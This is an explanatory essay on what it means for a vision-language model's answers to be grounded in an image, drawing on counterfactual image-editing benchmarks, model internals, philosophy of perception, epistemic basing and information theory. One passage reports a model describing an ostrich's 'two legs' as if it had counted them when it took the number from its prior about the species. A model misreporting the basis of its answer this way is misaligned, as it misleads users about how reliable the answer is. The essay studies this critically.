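# What It Would Mean for a Multimodal Model's Statements to Be Grounded in What It Sees

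## What does it mean to say that a statement is grounded in an image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. When a model answers a question about a picture, it matters whether the answer comes from the picture. An answer that does is usually called "grounded", but the word has several meanings, and an answer can be grounded in one sense but not another. Saying that a model "sees" an image means that it processes the image as input, and implies nothing about experience.

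### One bird, two photographs

Someone edits a photograph of an ostrich so that the bird has three legs, then shows it to a vision-language model and asks, "How many legs does this animal have?" The model answers "two". The answer is false, and the obvious explanation is that the model relied on what it had learned about birds.

If we give the model the original photograph, it answers "two" again, this time correctly. We can't tell from that answer alone whether the legs in the picture affected it. If the model would have answered "two" whatever the legs looked like, it was right in the same way that someone who had only heard the word "ostrich" would be.

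The example comes from *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which reports a model answering "2" for both pictures in such a pair. The pictures come from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025). Vo and colleagues had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add a leg, so the "photographs" are photorealistic generated images, which makes no difference to the question. After checking the results by hand, they kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The five leading models they tested counted the legs correctly in every unmodified picture, but in only about 1% of the pictures of birds with an extra leg.

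Newer models do better on these tests overall but still make the mistake. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed four recent commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI a picture of a three-legged flightless bird, and the models answered "two" in all 21 runs. That result comes from a single hard picture. On a sample of 128 questions from the same benchmark, two of the four models scored 63% and 51%, while the models of early 2025 had averaged 17% on the full set.

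An edited pair is two images that differ in one detail, so that the same question has a different right answer for each. The prior is the answer the model would give based on the question and its training, without the visual detail asked about. For the ostrich, the prior is two. The model needs the image even to arrive at this prior, because the question mentions only "this animal" and the image has to show that the animal is a bird.

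### From pixels to words

A model can miss a third leg that is plainly in the picture because information about the leg can be lost at several points between the image and the answer. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes a template that most current models share, which consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

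The encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, commonly 14, 16 or 32 pixels on a side. A 336 × 336 pixel image gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches at 14 pixels each side, and a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 49 at 32 pixels. The encoder then turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its layers mix in information from the other patches. The resulting vectors are the image tokens, and the model uses only these tokens in all later processing of the image.

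The size of the patches can determine the answer. Zhang and colleagues also gave their three-legged bird to Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights they could alter. The legs took up 16 image tokens, and the model answered "two" in nine runs out of ten. They then changed the first step of the encoder so that the same picture, with no added pixels, yielded 280 tokens for the legs, and the model answered "three" in all five runs. This suggests that much of the error for this bird came from the encoder's first step. Other errors persist despite the extra tokens. When the researchers gave the model four times as many tokens for an Audi logo redrawn with five rings instead of four, it still answered "four" every time.

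Next comes the connector. A language model works on text tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and it represents each one as a vector too. The connector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the kind the language model accepts. Often this is a single matrix multiplication, *h* = *Wv*, where *v* is the vector for an image token, *W* is a matrix of learned numbers and *h* is the result. Some connectors also merge neighbouring tokens to save computation, which costs detail. From here on the ostrich is a run of vectors in the same sequence as the vectors for "How", "many" and "legs". (Some models bring the image in through extra layers inside the language model instead.)

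The language model, or decoder, is a stack of layers (28 and 32 in two of the models that Zhou and colleagues studied). Each layer updates the vector at every position in the sequence, partly through attention, which draws information from earlier positions into the current one, and partly through a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is how information about the legs can get from the image positions to the end of the question, where the answer begins. The vectors inside the model are called its activations, or inner states.

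After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model picks the most probable token or draws one at random from the distribution, then adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning this way before the answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer.

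One consequence of the formula matters for testing. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them, and

log [ p("three") / p("two") ] = z_three − z_two.

A researcher can therefore use the change in the margin to measure whether the third leg pushed the model towards "three", even when the model still answers "two".

Researchers have two main ways to examine the states in between. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, trained one at every layer to pick out a count from one to nine. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it. A state swap tests whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on both ostriches, replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and checks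 whether the output changes. The two methods can give different results. Zhou and colleagues found that in many cases a probe could read the edited count in the middle layers, where swaps had little effect on the answer.

The numbers in these matrices come from training, which usually happens in stages. Encoders mostly learn from images with captions. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) describes the best-known method, CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to match captions to images. The original version used 400 million pairs. Captions seldom give the number of an animal's legs, so this objective does not directly train an encoder to represent it. An encoder can still learn it, since Vo and colleagues read leg counts from encoder activations with 95% accuracy.

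The language model learns mainly from text. Training adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If birds have two legs in that text, "two" becomes a very good guess after a question about a bird's legs. Fine-tuning is later training on a narrower set of examples or on feedback, usually to make the model more helpful and accurate. It can substantially change how much the model relies on the picture rather than on its prior expectations. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on edited pairs, its accuracy on the examples they analysed rose from 12% to 65%.

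### Older uses of the word

The best-known use of "grounding" in artificial intelligence concerns meaning in general. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) discussed programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. A person can interpret the output of such a program, but Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

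Harnad's illustration is a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this book alone looks up one unknown word, finds other unknown words in its definition, looks those up, and never learns what any of them mean. Harnad thought this task difficult but conceivable, since code-breakers do something like it with the help of a language they already know. He thought it impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary, and that is closer to the position of a program that has only symbols.

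Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory input. A system would tell two horses apart using "iconic" representations, which are copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors. It would also have "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that separate horses from everything else, and the name "horse" would attach to these. A modern vision encoder looks rather like an attempt to build such a system, so adding one to a language model might seem enough to ground the model's words.

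Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it does not. Part of the confusion, on their account, is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as the name "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept to sensory and motor representations within the same system, such as "football" to the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
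- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand one another.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, as when a medical program looks up symptoms in its database.

The ostrich example shows how much these kinds of grounding can differ. As an answer about ostriches in general, "two" has excellent relational and epistemic grounding. The word "ostrich" is associated with "bird", "bird" is associated with "two legs", and any encyclopedia confirms the answer. These same associations lead the model to answer incorrectly about the edited photograph.

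Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The other four kinds connect representations to other representations, or assume that the speakers' words and the stored facts already have meaning. The same objection applies to Harnad's solution, because linking the word "horse" to an inner image of a horse doesn't explain what makes that image an image of horses. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

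Researchers disagree about whether language models can have this kind of grounding. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that they can, even when they have learned from text alone, while Cojocariu considers the problem unsolved. In a blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. They also hold that a system can have inner states that are about things without understanding anything or being conscious.

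Unlike the ostrich case, experiments on sensorimotor grounding test how words in general connect with how things generally look. Jones and colleagues borrowed a method from research on human readers. A sentence about an eagle in the sky implies spread wings, and a sentence about an eagle in its nest implies folded ones, though neither mentions wings. The researchers checked whether a model that handles both text and images placed each sentence closer to the matching picture. It did so for shape and colour but not for size or orientation. Even a model that passed on every feature could still get the legs of a particular ostrich wrong.

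Computer vision uses the term more narrowly still. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit explain that visual grounding there traditionally means finding the region of an image that matches a phrase. The phrase describes one object, and the model returns a box around it, often as four numbers that give the coordinates of the corners. They widen the definition to include questions and instructions as well as descriptions, but the task is still to locate things. Given "the ostrich's legs", a model that is good at this would draw a box around all three. It might still answer "two" when asked how many there are, because the box and the number are separate outputs. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report some evidence that the two skills are separate in practice, from research in which training models to locate objects did not lead them to invent fewer objects.

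### Asking about one answer

None of these uses quite captures what went wrong with the ostrich. Harnad's question is whether a model's words mean anything at all. The question here is about a particular statement on a particular image, and answering one does not answer the other. Even if "two" and "legs" mean exactly the same thing to the model as to its users, its answer about the ostrich could still come entirely from the prior. The answer could also depend on the legs in the picture even if the words mean nothing to the model, just as the number on a turnstile depends on how many people walk through, though the digits mean nothing to the turnstile.

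There are at least four things one might want to know about the answer "two".

One kind of grounding is causal. A statement has it when it depends, in the right way, on what the image shows. "In the right way" is needed because the image nearly always has some influence on the answer. Suppose a model recognizes an ostrich by its neck and feathers and infers that it has two legs. The picture influenced that answer, and a picture of a spider would probably have produced "eight". But the legs themselves contributed nothing, so the model would still answer "two" if the photograph were edited to show three. The extreme case is a mirage, in which the model confidently describes an image it was never given.

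A statement has informational grounding when it, or an inner state behind it, reduces uncertainty about what the image shows. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two ostrich photographs the model sees, and a listener who can't see the photograph hears only the model's answer. If the model answers "two" either way, the listener has only a 50% chance of guessing which photograph was shown. If the model counts correctly, the listener knows which one it was. The definition includes inner states because a probe might find the correct count in the model's layers even when the answer doesn't reflect it.

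Something can carry information without representing anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the standard example of smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it. A statement has representational grounding when it expresses an inner state that stands for a feature of the scene and can be correct or incorrect about it. This distinguishes two errors that would produce the same wrong answer about the edited photograph. The model may have an inner state that represents the number of legs on this bird incorrectly. Or it may have one that correctly represents three legs, but give an answer that expresses something else, such as how many legs ostriches usually have.

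Reference is the relation between an expression such as "that dog" and the particular thing it is about. In the question, "this animal" refers to the bird in the picture, even when the bird has an extra leg. The answer "two" could be about that bird, in which case it is false for the edited photograph. It could also be a remark about ostriches in general, which would be true for both photographs but wouldn't answer the question.

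Representational grounding and reference are connected to Harnad's problem because both require that something in the model be about something in the world. A convincing argument that nothing in a vision-language model is about anything would rule out both, but it would not affect causal or informational grounding.

These distinctions also bear on honesty, which here means not misrepresenting what one takes to be true or what one's statement is based on. A statement can be honest and false. If the model's inner state represents the edited ostrich as having two legs and the model answers "two", it is mistaken but hasn't misrepresented anything. But a model can also misrepresent the basis for its answer. In one run that Zhang and colleagues quote, Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that "the animal is a bird (rhea), which has two legs". Its answer then described "its two legs (one planted straight down and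 one angled to the side)", as though it had looked and counted. If the bird had been an ordinary one, that description might have been accurate in every detail and still have given a false impression of where the number came from.

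## When has the image caused the statement in the right way?

Causal grounding requires a statement to depend, in the right way, on what the image shows. Philosophers of perception have tried to specify what "in the right way" means in order to explain what it takes for a person to see something. Their examples apply quite well to models if we replace the person's visual experience with the model's answer.

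### Grice's clock and pillar

Grice (1961) argued in *The Causal Theory of Perception* that a person doesn't necessarily see a clock on a shelf just because there is a clock in front of their eyes and it looks to them as if there is one. Suppose an expert produces that impression by stimulating the person's brain, and it would continue if someone took the clock away. The impression is accurate, but Grice held that the person doesn't see the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing the impression. In another of his examples, a man seems to see a pillar, and there is a pillar exactly where he seems to see it, but a hidden mirror in front of it reflects a different pillar that looks the same, so he sees the reflected pillar.

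Not everyone shares these judgements. In *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception*, Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2016) analysed the answers of 68 people, nearly all students, who rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that they would see the object in cases like Grice's. The average was 2.1 for the pillar but 4.4 for the clock, where 25% chose 1 and 15% chose 10. Roberts and colleagues conclude that ordinary intuitions strongly support, at most, a rule that nothing may block the line of sight. Snowdon, whose paper Noe and Thompson reprint in *Vision and Mind* (2002), accepts Grice's verdicts but thinks there may be a better explanation of them. Even if people fail to see objects that have no effect on them, it doesn't follow that seeing an object always consists in its having an effect.

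Both objections are about the ordinary concept of seeing. Causal grounding is a requirement we choose to place on a model's statements. Whatever "see" means, someone who asks about the ostrich's legs has good reason to want the legs to affect the answer.

Grice himself raised a problem that is more serious here, which is that too many things count as causes. The sun and a person's own eyes help cause the person's impression of a clock, but the person sees neither. Grice considered the proposal that the object seen is the one whose alteration would change only some of the person's impressions, whereas altering the sun would change them all. He rejected it because of a case in which several hidden torches each light up one object on a dark night. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, yet nobody sees the torch. He instead explained the right kind of causing by example.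 An object has to contribute to the impression in the way that a hand in good light contributes to its looking as if there is a hand there, and specialists can tell us what that way is.

Any part of an image can trivially be a cause of a model's answer. In a standard model, attention uses a softmax to give every earlier position in the sequence a weight above zero, so a change to any patch of the image can reach the logits. If we repaint a cloud behind the ostrich, the probability of "two" will move, perhaps in the sixth decimal place. If causing the answer were enough to ground it, the cloud would ground it as well as the legs do. Asking a specialist doesn't help much either. A researcher can list every multiplication between the pixels and the answer, which nobody can do for a human brain, but we can't tell from the list alone whether the legs made a difference that matters.

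### Lewis's pattern of dependence

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, looked for the answer in what would have happened if the scene had been different. He began with the idea that someone sees if the scene before their eyes causes an experience that matches it, then found cases where this happens but the person doesn't see. In one, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a certain landscape whenever the light in front of him passes a threshold. By chance he is facing a landscape like that, and the light is bright enough to trigger the electrodes. A model that answered "two" to every sufficiently bright picture would be right about the ordinary ostrich in much the same way.

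The man with the light meter doesn't see the landscape, because his experience doesn't depend on the details of the scene. A different landscape, equally bright, would have given him the same experience. An unusual mechanism doesn't rule out seeing. Lewis thought that a prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and electrodes would let blind people see. Nor does it matter if the experience rarely matches the scene. If the prosthetic eye has a loose wire and works only when the wire happens to touch its contact, the person still sees at those moments.

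Lewis's condition is that there must be a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses that don't overlap, such that:

1. any scene in the large class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
2. any two scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

Clause 2 is needed because an experience with very little content can match many scenes. Any pitch-dark scene would produce the same matching experience of darkness, but Lewis took seeing to be a capacity to discriminate. A model that answered "an animal" to every question about animals would also fail to discriminate. The condition can be met to different degrees, depending on the size of the class, the number of subclasses, and how good the match is.

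The dependence also has to run from the scene to the experience. Lewis imagines a man who hallucinates at random while a fast computer predicts his hallucinations and lights up a screen in front of him to match. The match is reliable, but the screen has no effect on what he experiences. Test designers can produce matches of this kind by accident. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical model only the text of questions about chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 55.3%, higher than that of two systems that also received the X-rays. On a part of the test where every finding mentioned was present, it scored 91.8%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Those answers agreed with the images because of how the questions were chosen.

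### The condition for a model

Let *v* and *v′* be an edited pair that differs in one detail *d*, such as the number of legs. Let *q* be the question, *a* the right answer for *v*, and *a′* the right answer for *v′*. The model's margin in favour of *a* when it receives an image *x* is

m(x) = log [ p(a | x, q) / p(a′ | x, q) ]

and the answer depends on *d* in the direction that *d* warrants when

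Δ = m(v) − m(v′) > 0.

Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.98 and "three" 0.01 for the ordinary ostrich, and 0.90 and 0.08 for the edited one. The margins are log 98 ≈ 4.6 and log 11.25 ≈ 2.4, so Δ is about 2.2. The extra leg has cut the odds of "two" against "three" by a factor of nearly nine, but "two" is still the most probable answer.

A positive Δ means that the detail pushed the answer in the right direction. Lewis's clause 1 is stronger, because it requires that the model would give the right answer to each picture, so that m(v) > 0 and m(v′) < 0. Many models draw their answers at random from the distribution, and Lewis allowed for something similar in a later postscript, which Noe and Thompson also reprint. He held that if a scene gives only a certain chance of a matching experience, a higher chance makes a stronger case for calling it seeing. For a model that reasons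 before it answers, a researcher can estimate the probability of each answer by running the model many times on each picture.

A positive Δ on a single pair proves little, because almost any edit moves the margin a bit, and irrelevant edits could easily move it in the right direction about half the time. A researcher therefore needs many pairs, and control edits that change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky. The control edits should leave the margin roughly unchanged.

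Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested the stronger requirement on 16 models in *CounterCount*. They built 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an edited version in which an image generator had changed the number of some familiar part, for example by giving a car six wheels. The models chose the right number 91.6% of the time on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the time on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Those averages imply that a typical model got both pictures right in between 41% and 50% of the pairs. In 77% of the errors, the model gave the usual number for that kind of thing.

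Scores on the ordinary pictures alone would have been misleading. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on them (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, while Gemma-4-31B, a model with public weights, got 64.6%.

Lewis described seeing as a capacity to discriminate. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a more direct test of that capacity, in which the model receives the original and edited images together and has to compare the detail. Showing both images often helped, particularly with counts and layouts, but in several domains models still made many errors that followed the prior.

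### Dependence on one thing and not another

Asking whether the image caused the answer is a poor question without specifying an alternative to the image. If a model sees a picture of a two-legged ostrich and is asked how many legs the animal has, it answers "two". Its answer would change if the picture showed a spider, and probably if there were no picture, but not if the ostrich had three legs. Beyond such comparisons, there is no further fact about whether the answer depends on the picture.

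Alzahrani and colleagues have evidence that models use the image in this lopsided way. They replaced the names in their questions with general words, asking about an animal's parts instead of a parrot's, and the results hardly changed. The models were therefore getting the subject from the picture and the number from what they knew about the subject. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognizing the subject causes some of the errors. Vo and colleagues had found that removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points in models from early 2025.

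Even for a single detail, a model's answer can be more sensitive to some changes in the image than to others. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual number for 22–36% of the pictures edited to add parts, but for 64–67% of those edited to remove them. A model's answer might thus change if a dog had five legs instead of four, but not if it had three. Anyone who claims that the answer is causally grounded should specify which differences in the image would have changed it.

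This also clears up a difficulty in Lewis's account. His colleague John Bigelow had pointed out that a scene which produces a matching experience might be an "island", meaning that every slightly different scene would produce the same experience and so fail to match it, while very different scenes would again produce matching experiences. The ordinary ostrich is such an island. The answer is wrong if we change the ostrich's legs, but right again if we replace it with a dog or a spider. Lewis thought such cases satisfied his main condition and were at worst doubtful.

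However, Lewis's own 1980 paper contains a case that his condition gets wrong. A wizard casts a spell that makes Lewis hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to match the scene, wizard included. Lewis considered this a clear case of not seeing. Four years later Cliff Landesman pointed out that it met Lewis's condition, because Lewis would have seen normally in all the ordinary scenes without a wizard. Lewis replied that several lesser defects (the odd mechanism, the low chance of a match and the island) could together outweigh the main condition. It seems simpler to ask about particular alternatives. Lewis's experience depends on the wizard's presence, since without the wizard he wouldn't be hallucinating, but it doesn't depend on the colour of the wizard's hat.

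Lewis might have resisted comparing alternatives, because in a note to the postscript he rejects the idea that a cause can bring something about under one description but not under another. But the comparison doesn't require that idea, because a two-legged ostrich and a three-legged one are different scenes, not one scene under two descriptions.

### The censor

Lewis admitted that one of his cases was hard. In it, his eye works perfectly, and the scene causes a matching experience in the normal way. But a censor is standing by to make sure that he has exactly this experience whatever the scene is. The scene happens to be the right one, so the censor does nothing. If it had been any different, the censor would have caused the same experience by other means.

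On Lewis's condition this isn't seeing, since no change in the scene would have changed the experience. He accepted that verdict because the censor's victim can't tell anything apart by sight. One objection is that the censor never acted, and that everything would have been normal without it. Lewis answered that the censor's inactivity is part of how the experience came about, and that we shouldn't hold it fixed when we ask about other scenes.

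In *Censored Vision*, Le Catt (1982), a pen name of Lewis's, called this a clear case of seeing. He argued that an intermediate stage, such as a signal in the optic nerve, lies between the scene and the experience. A different scene would have produced a different signal. If the signal had been different while the scene stayed the same, the censor would have had no cue to act, and a different experience would have followed. Each step therefore depends on the one before, even though the experience doesn't depend on the scene. Le Catt held that this "stepwise" dependence is enough for seeing. Under his own name, Lewis agreed that it explains why people are inclined to say that the person sees, but denied that the person does.

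Some models seem to contain components that override visual information with prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes tests on pictures in which an object's visible colour conflicts with its usual one. When the researchers disabled the components they had identified as an override, 68–96% of the answers that had followed prior knowledge flipped, compared with 0.8–7.5% of those that had followed the image. On a harder set, which included pictures such as a cube-shaped watermelon, the figures were 38–59% and 4–14%. Apparently the visible colour had often got far enough through the model to decide the answer, and the override then replaced it.

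State swaps come close to the situation Le Catt asks us to imagine. If an activation from the run on the three-legged ostrich turns the answer for the ordinary one into "three", there is stepwise dependence through that activation. Such a change isn't guaranteed, since many of Zhou and colleagues' swaps in the middle layers had little effect. The comparison with the censor is also limited, because the override in a model is built in. Le Catt's argument depends on the censor being separate from the mechanism that produces the experience, and he said that if it is built in, there is no clear verdict that the person sees.

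Lewis's stricter view is more useful for judging statements. Someone who reads the answer "two" wants to know that the answer would have been different if the number of legs had been different. Stepwise dependence inside the model doesn't guarantee that, though an engineer may be able to infer from it that the fault can be repaired.

### Shortcuts in the picture

A statement can also depend on the image through what philosophers call a "deviant" causal chain, one that leads from the right cause to the right effect in the wrong way. The best-known examples in machine vision come from chest X-rays.

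In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers, which output a score and no text, on X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Chance is 0.5. On the pooled X-rays from these two sites, a rule that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

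A network could follow that rule, because the hospital can be recognized from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both places. The features that identified the hospital included the markers showing which side of the body is which. The pneumonia classifier trained on both sites had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from them and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. To check the explanation, the researchers built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one site as at the other. Training on these sets instead of a balanced one improved the results on new X-rays from the two sites but not on those from Indiana.

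Printed words can have the same effect. The essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows that the heart, the printed word "PORTABLE" and the letter L marking the patient's left side all pushed a network towards diagnosing an enlarged heart on an X-ray. Portable machines are for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the label is good evidence of illness, but relying on it isn't what a doctor means by reading the X-ray.

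Whether such a route is deviant depends on the question. If we ask what a sign says, the model ought to read it. If we ask how many legs the ostrich in a photograph has, and the photograph carries the caption "three-legged ostrich", a model that reads the caption and answers "three" gives a correct answer that depends on the image but not on the legs. Vo and colleagues tested text that suggests the wrong answer. They printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on their edited pictures, and counting accuracy fell by a further two to six points.

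Ordinary test sets can't separate these routes, since X-rays with and without pneumonia also differ in hospital, machine and markers. An edited pair can, provided the edit changes only the pixels that show the detail. If someone adds a third leg to the bird and leaves the caption alone, the caption can't be what changed the answer. But image editors can leave traces, and a model might detect them and answer "three" because the bird has been altered. Edits by the same tool that leave the legs alone would help to expose this. So would a range of edits to one, three and four legs, since the traces are unlikely to reveal the number. Lewis's demand for many different scenes, each with its own matching response, therefore also helps to detect reliance on editing traces, although he didn't have this use in mind.

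### What an answer rests on

Epistemologists have a parallel problem with beliefs. A person may have several reasons that would support a belief but hold it because of only one. The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. In an example from *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie. His belief is based on the cookie, even though that is a bad reason. In the same example, Jessie has a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into her head, so her beliefs have a cause but aren't based on anything.

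Most accounts say that the reason must cause the belief, and they run into deviant chains too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga. He suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but isn't his reason for it. The entry covers several repairs, which differ in how well they suit a model if we put its answers in the place of beliefs:

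- Kevin McCain counts only direct causes as reasons. That removes Sylvia, but it would also remove the image, since the direct cause of a model's answer is the activations in its last layer.
- John Turri requires the causing to manifest a settled disposition to form beliefs in a certain way. This fits models better. A model that counts legs correctly on dogs, insects and altered birds has such a disposition. A network that relies on "PORTABLE" labels has one too, and its diagnosis does rest on the label.
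- Ru Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that it supports it. To apply this, we would need to know whether the model represents the legs as evidence at all.

For the ordinary ostrich, the prior and the visible legs both support "two", so a further question is whether the answer can rest on the image even if the prior produced it. Marshall Swain's account lets a belief rest on a reason that didn't cause it but would have done if the actual cause had been absent. He was responding to Keith Lehrer's case of a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent because of a card reading, and who also has a sound argument for it that could never have convinced him by itself. On Swain's account, the belief rests on the argument as well. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, since the cards alone had produced the belief.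 *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* suggests that without the override, the image would often determine a vision-language model's answer. Swain's rule would therefore count many answers that came from the prior as resting on the image, including ones that an extra leg wouldn't have changed.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or give up the belief after losing the reason. This is close to Lewis's condition and easy to test, since a researcher can cover the legs and ask the model again. Bondy also mentions accounts based on what people would say if asked to defend the belief.

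That last approach gives the wrong result for models. If a speaker's defence of a belief settled what the belief rests on, Qwen3.8-27B's answer about the rhea would rest on the legs it described, even though it took the number of legs from the species. A model could also hardly ever misreport its grounds. On a causal or dispositional account, the report can be false, and a researcher can check it by changing the legs in the image.

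## When does a statement carry information about the image?

A model's answers are informationally grounded to the extent that someone who can't see the picture can learn about it from them. This depends less on whether the answers are right than one might expect. If the right answer to a question is "yes" for 90% of pictures, a model that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time, but its answers give a listener no information about the picture. A model that is always wrong about a yes-or-no question can still tell a listener the right answer, because a listener who knows the model is always wrong can reverse what it says.

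### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske set out the best-known account of what it is for one thing to carry information about another in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which he later summarized in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). Let r be a signal, such as the reading on a fuel gauge, and let k be what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that s is F (that the tank has fuel in it, say) when

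P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

In words, the signal makes it certain that s is F when it wasn't certain before. The condition on k explains why a "yes" carried no information on the chest X-rays where every finding mentioned was present. Anyone who knew the test was built that way was already certain of the answer.

The probability also has to reflect a lawful connection. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room, but not about that of a room next door that happens to be just as warm. Dretske's reason, much like Lewis's, is that the thermometer would have shown something else if its own room had been colder, but not if only the room next door had been.

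Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a bird is an ostrich (0.91) and that it has three legs (0.91), but not that it is a three-legged ostrich, because the probability of both together might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C gives B a probability of 0.91 and B gives A a probability of 0.91, C may give A a probability below 0.9, so C would not carry the information that A is true even though each link meets the threshold. Dretske also wanted to keep information close to knowledge. If you draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, and he saw no reason to say that you have the information that it is.

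Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that real measurements hardly ever meet this standard. A Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, but it would be absurd to conclude that it gives no information. Suppes also thought that information does decay as it passes along a chain of sources, and that a theory should allow for this.

His view suits vision-language models better. When a model draws its answer at random from the softmax distribution, every answer has some chance of appearing with every picture, so no answer makes anything about the picture certain. If carrying information requires certainty, even a model that counted legs almost perfectly would carry no information about them. Dretske did allow us to treat some possibilities as irrelevant, such as the spring in a gauge suddenly going soft, but a random draw that the model makes every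 time it answers is harder to set aside.

### Shannon's averages

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, from which Dretske started, measures amounts of information and needs no threshold. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If X has several possible outcomes x, then

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x).

The unit is the bit. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the roll of a die has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and an outcome that is already certain has none. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

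I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

which is never negative, and is zero when X and Y are independent.

For a test of a vision-language model, let Q be the question, V the image and A the right answer. The conditional mutual information

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

is the information that the image adds about the right answer for someone who already has the question. If the question is "What colour is the ripe banana?", the image adds very little. This quantity describes the test and not the model. To describe a model, we can put its answer M in place of the image. I(A; M | Q) is then the amount that a listener who knows the question learns about the right answer from the model.

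These are averages, and Dretske thought that they therefore left out what he wanted to define, which was the information a particular signal carries. One can average the amounts of information in several messages but not their contents. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

### Accuracy without information

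Suppose the question is always "Is there a dog in this picture?" and 90% of the pictures contain a dog. Before hearing the model, a listener's uncertainty is

H(A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

No answer can carry more than that about whether there is a dog. Four possible models compare as follows:

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Information about the right answer |
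|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90% | 0 bits |
| Always follows the image | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Always gives the opposite of the truth | 0% | 0.47 bits |
| "No" to every picture without a dog, and to 20 of every 90 with one | 80% | 0.19 bits |

A listener learns nothing from the model that always answers "yes", because the probability of a dog is 90% both before and after the answer. The model that is always wrong removes all uncertainty for a listener who knows how it behaves, because they can reverse its answer.

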